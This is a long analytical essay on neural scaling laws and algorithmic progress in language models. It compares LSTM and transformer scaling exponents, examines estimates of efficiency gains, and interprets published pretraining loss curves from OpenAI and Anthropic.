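For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers agreed with both predictions within their margins of error. Estimating γ relies on trained models, but transformers and Mamba, a state space model, gave the same values.

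In this theory, more data helps mainly by extending a model's horizon, which is how far back in the text it can use information. The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within that horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and simple word-count models to fail at this and have much worse exponents. They think many deep architectures, possibly including state space models, share the same exponent and that their curves differ only in height. They tested horizons of a few tens of tokens, so the result may not hold for models that process whole books.

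### Exponents without help from the data

The power laws may not need to come from the data at all. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained networks on random walks through graphs, and the loss followed a power law even when the walks contained no power-law correlations. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the mechanics of the network fix the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture mostly affect the height of the curve. They combine three effects:

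- As a model's predictions become more confident, the softmax that produces its probabilities passes back weaker and weaker corrections. This makes part of the loss fall as the cube root of training time, and so roughly as D^(−1/3).
- A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. The resulting error is proportional to 1/width.
- Successive layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth.

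The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, both errors fall as N^(−1/3), and the best split between model size and data gives a compute exponent of 1/6 (about 0.167).

Hoffmann and colleagues' transformers come close to this, with an exponent of 0.154. The transformers that Gundlach and colleagues and Porian and colleagues trained, on different data and with a different tokenizer, do not; their exponents are around 0.1. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and become universal later, once predictions are sharp. If so, the small models in the LSTM comparison may still have been in the early phase, and their slopes would be a poor guide to larger runs. The theory also implies that a mixture of experts should not change the exponents, but *Towards Greater Leverage* found that the advantage of a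 mixture of experts grows with compute.

### Running out of memory

A learner can have a lower exponent than the data allow if extra compute doesn't help it use more of the text. The LSTM's fixed-size memory is the most obvious candidate for such a limit, and Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *L²M* why it should matter. They used large language models to estimate how much information the first half of a passage gives about the second, and found that the amount grows as a power of the passage's length. A model has to carry this information in its stored state, so the state must grow at least as fast. A transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its state grows automatically. An LSTM or a state space model of a given size has a fixed state, so it can keep up only if the whole model gets larger.

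Their experiments with GPT-2 and Mamba on 4,096-token passages from books fit this. A GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and a Mamba with 130 million performed about equally well near the beginning of a passage, but GPT-2 was ahead later in the passage. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters started behind a Mamba with 790 million and caught up by the end. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly seen LSTMs stop improving partway through a passage.

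This explains a gap that widens along the passage, but not a lower scaling exponent. Chen and colleagues distinguish their condition from scaling laws, which usually hold the length of the text fixed. According to the horizon theory, if a model can never use more than m tokens, its loss levels off at the uncertainty that remains after m tokens, however much data it sees. If the number of tokens it can use grows with scale, but more slowly than the horizon, its loss keeps falling with a smaller exponent. If that number grew only as the square root of the horizon, the exponent would be halved.

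An ordinary LSTM's memory grows slowly as weights are added. A layer of width w stores w numbers, but with an input of the same width it has about 8w² weights, so ten times the memory takes a hundred times the weights. xLSTM's matrix memory can grow with the square of the width, which may be why its curve is nearly parallel to the transformer's.

### Other ways to get a worse slope

An algorithm can also fall behind because of how people scale it. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of a model-size term that falls as N^(−1/3) and a data term that falls as D^(−1/3). If N and D both grow as the square root of compute, the exponent for compute is 1/6. If N instead grows as C^(3/4) and D as C^(1/4), the data term falls only as C^(−1/12) and eventually dominates, which halves the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues similarly advised spending most extra compute on larger models. The exponent changes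 gradually, so over a limited range the change looks like a bend in the curve. Uneven scaling probably doesn't explain the LSTM result, because Gundlach and colleagues gave all their models the same number of tokens per parameter, and a ratio that is wrong by a constant factor mainly raises the curve.

Optimizers could have a similar effect. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) tested five optimizer variants on regression with random features, a simplified model that theorists often use to study scaling. Preconditioned optimizers, which rescale each update to suit the shape of the loss, consistently had steeper exponents in model size. The paper leaves open whether this carries over to large language models. In the Gundlach experiments, AdamW and SGD had nearly parallel curves, which suggests that it may not. But Gundlach and colleagues also found it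 nearly impossible to scale a transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also warns that better tuning could substantially change a fitted law if it helps some model sizes more than others.

Finally, the exponent may depend on how well an architecture suits the structure of the data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) generated artificial sentences by repeatedly expanding each symbol into a group of new ones, and trained networks to predict the last token. In theory and in experiments, convolutional networks improved faster with data than transformers. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it can combine evidence from across a sentence and detect the grammar with fewer examples. This result contradicts the idea that the data alone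 set the exponent, but it may not apply to natural data. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments on photographs, transformers gained on convolutional networks as the data grew.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a more practical case, a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms. When trained on the same data, networks with the symmetries of space built in had different scaling exponents for model size, data and compute than networks without them.

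### Choosing the data

If the data determines the exponent, choosing better data should change it. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that in theory, error can fall exponentially with the size of the training set, instead of as a power law, if one ranks the examples well and discards the least useful. In tests on three image datasets, ResNets trained on data pruned this way improved faster than a power law.

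The quantization model suggests why selecting training examples could raise the exponent, and by how much for text. In a random sample, most new examples exercise skills the model already has. If someone could pick just enough examples of each skill, the data needed would grow in proportion to the number of skills, and the exponent for data would rise from α/(α+1) to α. In the artificial puzzles, where α was 0.4, the exponent would rise from 0.29 to 0.40. For the Pythia language models, where α was 0.083, it would rise from 0.077 to 0.083, a negligible gain. Someone would also have to find the rare examples in a much larger pool.

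Ranking examples is difficult in practice. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately work badly when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, where the largest gains should be. For web text, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the compute efficiencies of most older collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Data selection can explain why exponents differ between studies, but not why they would differ between two families trained on the same text.

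### Several slopes in one family

Even a single family may not have a single exponent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, at a budget C₁, it is

L = E + A·C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The exponent is c₀ far below C₁ and c₀ + c₁ far above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and another slope.

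This formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues instead tested it by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks, while no simpler formula was best on more than 14 percent. Most of these tasks measured something other than a language model's loss. For that loss, an ordinary power law with a floor predicted the held-out results to within 0.2 percent, and the broken version did better in four cases out of five. Over the ranges tested, the loss followed a simple curve much more closely than most other measures did.

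That gives little protection against a sharp break further out. A transformer learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, and Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of its curve only after including runs with at least 720. More precise measurements would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a break adds 0.03 to the exponent. At a tenth of the compute where the break occurs, a wide bend (f = 1) puts the reducible loss about 0.3 percent below the straight line, which is less than the usual variation between runs. With a sharp bend (f = 0.2), the difference is less than one part in ten million. Extending the LSTM's slope from a tenfold range of compute to modern budgets assumes that no such break lies in between.

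### Can any theory account for the LSTM?

The older and modern transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. This fits every theory here, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 is more informative, because each theory needs an extra assumption to explain it.

In the surface theory, the transformer's exponent of 0.093 corresponds to about 22 dimensions and the LSTM's 0.067 to about 30, so the LSTM would have to represent the same text as a higher-dimensional surface. That is possible, but nobody has measured it. In the quantization model, the LSTM would have to need more parameters per skill as it learned more skills. With skill frequencies chosen to give the transformer its 0.093, the LSTM gets 0.067 if the parameters needed per skill rise about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in the number of skills. If the LSTM could not learn certain skills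 at all, its loss would have a higher floor instead. With the transformer's exponent, a floor of about 2.8 nats instead of 1.9 would reproduce the LSTM's measured improvement between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP. However, the separate fit for the LSTM put the floor close to 1.9, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Liu and Gore's theory concerns transformers. If it also applies to LSTMs, a single-layer LSTM could not reduce the error that falls with depth, so its curve would presumably flatten too early. But the two-layer LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained did worse than single-layer ones and had a lower exponent.

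The memory explanation has the most support, because it also predicts where in a passage the LSTM falls behind. The LSTMs in the Gundlach experiment passed the error signal back through only 32 tokens, about as far as the horizons that Cagnetta and colleagues measured in their small transformers. Since xLSTM and the quasi-LSTM scale about as well as the transformer, scaling would depend on how much a network can store, how fast that capacity grows, and how far back it learns to use context, rather than on whether it is recurrent.

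The data-based theories are also hard to refute, because they apply only to learners that are good enough. If Performer or a plain LSTM scales badly, a defender of these theories can always say that it wasn't good enough. The memory explanation is easier to test. An LSTM has little to remember in passages of 8 or 16 tokens, so its slope there should be close to the transformer's, and the gap between the slopes should grow as the passages get longer. If the slopes differed just as much in very short passages, poor tuning or some other weakness of the LSTM would be the more likely cause.

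## Did progress jump when transformers replaced LSTMs?

Progress probably did jump when transformers replaced LSTMs. At 2017 compute budgets, the transformer was worth roughly two to four years of ordinary progress, and its advantage over the LSTM may have grown several-fold since then. Both effects are hard to see in the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, which assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate.

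### A steady trend in published results

Ho and colleagues based that estimate on the losses of 231 language models on three standard test sets, to which they fitted

L = A/(N·e^(a·t))^α + B/(D·e^(b·t))^β

where t is time in years. The exponential factors stand for better algorithms, which make parameters and data count for more. Because compute is proportional to N·D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

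The central estimates are a = 0.06 and b = 0.90 per year. Their sum, 0.96, means that the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/0.96 years, or about 8.7 months. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives about 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Algorithms would improve 64-fold a year at the short end of that interval and 1.5-fold at the long end. The separate values of a and b tell us very little, because one estimate rises when the other falls and neither differs reliably from zero by itself.

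Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues did not find a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they caution against applying the trend to small models because some inventions may help only at large scale.

The formula cannot represent a sudden change. In it, the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, and all architectures share the exponents α and β, so an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018 differ only by two years of steady progress. Ho and colleagues attributed 79 percent of the improvement between two such models to the increase in model size and 21 percent to better algorithms.

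To measure the transformer's effect separately, they added a factor that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. The best fit was a 4.6 percent reduction, equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95 percent interval: 3.3 to 45.7). At the usual pace, a gain of that size takes nearly two years. This version of the formula allows a jump when the transformer arrives, but still no change of slope. It also ignores differences in how much text the models could use at once, which may understate the transformer's advantage on long passages.

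Another test let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, while choosing another year from 2016 to 2020 made much less difference. Ho and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, partly because they had few results from before 2017.

### The problem of unequal laboratories

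In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) questions the assumption that everyone has equally good algorithms in a given year. Some labs are ahead of others, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes algorithmic improvements to data and underestimates progress. If better algorithms let laboratories use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate for a true rate of 45 percent a year was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

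Whitfill doesn't know which situation is more common but offers one hint. The exponent β for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold algorithms fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so if selection bias explained the whole difference, they would have overstated that rate by a factor of about nine.

That factor applies to the yearly rate in logarithms, so a ninefold slower rate would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to about 3. The full correction is hard to believe, because in the controlled experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer alone had a gain of about 7 over the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that one reason is the range of their data. About 80 percent of their models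 with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents give similar curves. Even so, Anson Ho, who co-led the study, later described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Adding up the inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by measuring the gains from individual inventions. They replaced one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.17 with a newer activation function, 1.44 with rotary position encodings, and 1.87 with normalising values before each layer instead of after it. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

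These gains do not simply multiply. If they did, undoing four of the changes at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.33 when they compared fitted curves, and 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. They liken this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, produced only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

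Gundlach and colleagues think the largest changes pay off fully only at scale. They extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute level of 2023, and got a much larger total:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
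| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

This total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents. The gap is wider when both figures cover the same period. The 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023, and Ho's rate of 2.83-fold a year would give more than 90,000 over those eleven years.

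The total also depends on whether the transformer or the LSTM is given the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The published fits reproduce the total closely only if the transformer gets it. In that case, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match the modern transformer, according to the fits. If the LSTM gets the budget instead, a modern transformer can match it with about 1/365 of the compute. The 3,600 figure requires extending the LSTM's curve to nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP from a slope measured between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP. That extrapolation covers more than eight orders of magnitude, and Ho calls an extrapolation over five "heroic" in the same Epoch AI essay.

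### How sensitive is the total?

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by increasing and decreasing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficient A fixed instead.

The second range is misleadingly wide because fixing A makes the LSTM's line pivot at one FLOP. This changes its reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP from 3.36 nats to about 2.6 or 4.3, and the experiment found neither value. The range from 485 to 35,860 is consistent with the measurements and includes Ho's 22,000.

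It isn't a confidence interval, though, and poor tuning could explain more than a quarter of the difference in exponents. If better settings made the two curves parallel without changing the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's gain would be about 7 at every compute budget. Ho and colleagues, who assumed parallel curves, got almost the same number from the historical record.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

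The second-largest item in the accounting needed no new architecture, only Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to Kaplan's rule for splitting compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain by assuming that Hoffmann's fitted law is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Kaplan's rule sets N = 3.6 × 10^(−6)·C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4·C^0.27. Putting these into the law gives the loss that a developer following the rule would reach. With the best split between model size and data, reaching a loss L takes 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. Dividing the original budget by this amount gives the gain:

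M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain from correcting the split |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

Kaplan's rule was nearly perfect at 10^19 FLOP, so a developer testing it on small models would have found nothing wrong with it. Above that scale, the rule gives the model too little data, and the data term falls only as C^(−0.0756), half as steeply as the whole reducible loss does under the best split. The gain from using the best split instead eventually grows roughly as the square root of compute.

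It isn't clear how closely developers followed the rule. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues found a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The formula above gives about 26 for PaLM's budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it assumes a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, the size Kaplan's rule prescribes for that budget. With PaLM's actual size and data, Hoffmann's law puts the gain at about 3.7, close to Ho's figure. In its summary of Ho's study, Epoch AI equates the correction with 8 to 16 months of progress.

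### Progress that doesn't need scale

Before Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had sorted inventions by whether their benefits depend on compute, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They tested some on small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. Layer normalisation, rotary encodings and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, had a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. They also classed the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as dependent on scale, but based this on published results, not their own runs. Josephson, a member of the team, estimates in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that scale-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

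Small improvements can still add up, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first version, modelled on the smallest GPT-2, took 45 minutes in May 2024. By mid-2026, contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The average improvement cut training time by only about 4 percent, and none replaced the transformer.

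In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated the number of operations behind each speedrun record and concluded that nearly all of the speedup in elapsed time came from using fewer operations. Everything else, including any better use of the chips, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The speedrun is therefore a reasonable test of the claim that progress at small scale has been slow.

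How slow progress appears depends on the starting date. The research organisation METR (2026) counted a 31-fold speedup between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. But the first 20 records mostly applied or adapted known methods to GPT-2, a design from 2019. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.61-fold a year.

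This is close to the 1.58-fold a year that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues implies for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, but that figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of only 2.85-fold, while 1.61-fold a year gives almost 7-fold. The paper's accounting may therefore have missed some small improvements, but the contest's rate may also be higher because contestants tuned their methods to one target. Tests on models with 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters showed similar gains, slightly smaller in the larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, doubts that some of the tricks will scale.

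### How much came from the data?

The speedrun holds the training data fixed. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han varied it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they measured performance on ten mostly multiple-choice tests. Over the period, better data produced a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

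Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. However, the compute gains did not multiply, since their product would be 44-fold and the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. They also warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text and need more text. Many recipe changes kept large training runs stable, which matters little in small runs.

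All the recipes in this experiment were transformers, so the model gain of 1.24-fold a year, which is much slower than Ho's rate, describes progress after the switch. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes a similar view, that the transformer made a huge difference and other improvements to the core algorithm have added perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018. Byrnes also considers the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of tests between 2019 and 2026. As an illustration, not a measurement, he suggests that a factor of 6 could have come from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data.

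Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho's method, which can count the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that growing compute alone raises the measured gain over LSTMs by about 63 percent a year, nearly half of Ho's rate on a log scale. But this explanation depends on Gundlach's LSTM slope, and Ho's fit might have captured a steeper transformer curve in its shared exponents instead of its time trend.

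### A fifty-fold saving in one company

The company Magic reports much faster recent progress in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It says its models match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, and attributes this to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Magic measured loss per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. It found a 48-fold reduction in compute on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems.

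Part of the difference may reflect DeepSeek's choice to train on about 675 tokens per active parameter, far above the most efficient ratio. Under Hoffmann's law, this choice would increase the compute needed for an ordinary transformer of that size by a factor of only about 1.3, so it probably explains little of the saving.

On code, Magic's gain was 29 over DeepSeek's smaller V4 model and 48 over the larger one, which used nearly four times as much compute. The gain may have been greater over the larger model because Magic's curve is steeper. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek trained both models on almost the same amount of data, so nearly all the extra compute went into parameters, which would make the larger model less efficient.

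Magic's efficiency rose unevenly, by factors of 1.9, 11 and 24 between successive generations, with the last increase coming between July and September 2026. Many small changes can therefore look like a jump if a company combines them in one model. Magic also found that many changes that helped tiny models didn't help large ones. It now tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps it only if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale.

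### A jump, a kink or a gradual takeover?

Translation gives the clearest evidence of the transformer's effect, because the transformer's inventors published training compute along with test scores. From their figures, Sanderson and colleagues calculate that a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10^19, more than 20 times as much. A larger transformer used about 50 times less compute than a rival it matched. At Ho's pace of progress, reducing compute by a factor of 20 to 50 would take about three to four years.

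These comparisons probably favour the transformer. The second compared it with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and needs much more compute for a modest improvement. That ensemble also used convolutions instead of an LSTM. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain over a translation system from 2014, but that figure includes three years of other improvements. A jump of at least several-fold is still very likely, since Ho's method also indicates one and the controlled experiments found a gain of about 7-fold even at 10^16 FLOP.

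Such a jump is large when measured in compute but small when measured in loss. Ho estimates a 4.6 percent reduction in loss, and the Gundlach fits imply about 16 percent at 10^19 FLOP. Differences between laboratories could easily hide a 4.6 percent reduction in a plot of loss by date.

The evidence for a kink is weaker. If the LSTM and transformer curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, as the fits suggest, the record can't show the crossing, because compute budgets had passed that point long before anyone invented the transformer. Ho's test with a 2017 cutoff did find faster progress afterwards, but a single jump soon after the cutoff would also raise the estimated rate.

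In the 2017 translation results, the smaller transformer already beat rivals trained with much more compute. This doesn't fit a gradual takeover, in which transformers would have won first only at the largest compute budgets and replaced LSTMs elsewhere as compute grew. Adoption did take time, and the earliest GPT-type transformer in Ho's data dates from 2018. The transformer's lead may also have widened gradually after that, but the evidence for this is the LSTM slope from small experiments.

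A larger LSTM run would be a better test than another fit to old results. To match a well-tuned LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP, a modern transformer should need about a seventh of the compute if the curves are parallel, but only about a ninetieth if the measured slopes are right.

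## Has progress at the leading developers followed a smooth curve?

Progress at OpenAI has not followed a smooth curve over time. Its models' loss fell with GPT-4, barely changed for more than two years except in one large model, and then dropped quickly in 2026. OpenAI published losses and dates but no compute figures, so this doesn't show that the curve linking loss to compute has bent. Models also became much more capable while loss stayed the same, so even a smooth loss curve would not fully show what new models can do.

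### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. A base model is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI measures the losses on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76.

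These losses are far below 1.9, the irreducible loss that Gundlach and colleagues used for web text, because code is much easier to predict. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 is about what a model would get if it always had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line is based on less than ten months of releases and excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

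The earlier line averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At 0.022 a year, that fall would have taken more than three and a half years. It took about one year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, and only a few months if counted from the launch of ChatGPT. Loss then hardly changed over the next two years, and o3, released in April 2025, had a base model with a loss of 0.902. The recent decline is at most about twice as fast as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and possibly no faster. This comparison is rough because the early period has only two models, but it makes the long plateau look as unusual as the recent drop.

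### What the dates leave out

Suppose that all of OpenAI's models lie on one curve, L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is effective compute, so that it includes better algorithms. If ln C grows by g each year, the loss falls each year by about

α · g · (L − E)

With steady growth, the loss falls more slowly as it approaches the irreducible loss E, so a plot of loss against date should flatten. For the decline to have become seven times faster, the growth rate g must have risen more than sevenfold.

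How fast effective compute must have grown depends on E, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. The table shows the growth needed at a loss of 0.90 before the change and 0.82 after it, assuming the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers on web text.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
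| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |

If the irreducible loss is zero, which is surely too low, the recent decline requires less than the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for notable models. Only the slow progress of the earlier years would then need explaining. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, ordinary growth in compute is far too slow to explain the decline. Either algorithms improved very quickly, compute jumped after a delay, or a new method put OpenAI on a steeper curve. A smaller exponent would raise all these growth rates. The published losses fit every row of the table, so they can't show whether the compute curve has a kink.

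### A delay, then a catch-up?

A LessWrong commenter, gw, suggests that OpenAI delayed scaling up its pretraining and later caught up. If so, loss could have followed a smooth curve as compute increased, even if it stayed flat and then dropped over time.

OpenAI's choices in 2025 fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. GPT-4.5, the larger model, had a base loss of 0.876, lower than that of the models immediately before and after it.

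In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that Anthropic and Google had also released mostly small and medium-sized models that year. Press reports at the time said that large training runs had disappointed. The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected but that Anthropic used it to produce training data and feedback for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. A developer's best unreleased model can therefore improve without the improvement appearing in a record of released models.

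Larger training runs also had to wait for new data centres. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that serving users takes 44 percent of AI companies' compute. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, or about fivefold if the releases were three years apart. Former OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey argued that people had declared pretraining finished before the new data centres were ready.

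But catching up on compute probably can't explain the whole drop. Outside observers commonly estimate that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. On any curve of the form above, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would take over 2,500 times GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI can't have expanded a training run that much in less than two years. Either its algorithms or its training data improved substantially, or the measured losses are misleading.

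### Could the measurement be at fault?

Philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artefact. One reason is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published losses correct for this. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token makes each token harder to predict. If the new one fits 3 percent more, a model with GPT-4's ability would have a loss of about 0.94 per token instead of 0.91. The plateau would then hide real progress, and the recent change of pace would look larger than it was.

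The same correction weakens the argument from GPT-4.5. Its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.061 instead of 0.034, and reaching 0.76 would require a further compute increase of about 80-fold instead of over 2,500-fold. An 80-fold increase is still large for less than two years, but catching up and better algorithms together could plausibly provide it.

The choice of test data matters too. A base model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, without improving as much on other text. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose loss on code would be a poor measure of their general ability given what they trained on. This problem is also one reason these losses are hard to compare across developers.

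With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, which allows a direct comparison. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach this loss without special familiarity with that code. But Microsoft's result also comes without a compute budget, and one point isn't enough to estimate a slope.

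### Anthropic's curve and its compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to OpenAI's. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is much lower, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

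On the day Kaplan published the curve, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and some used far less. OpenAI had left this information out. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish thinks much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not just more compute.

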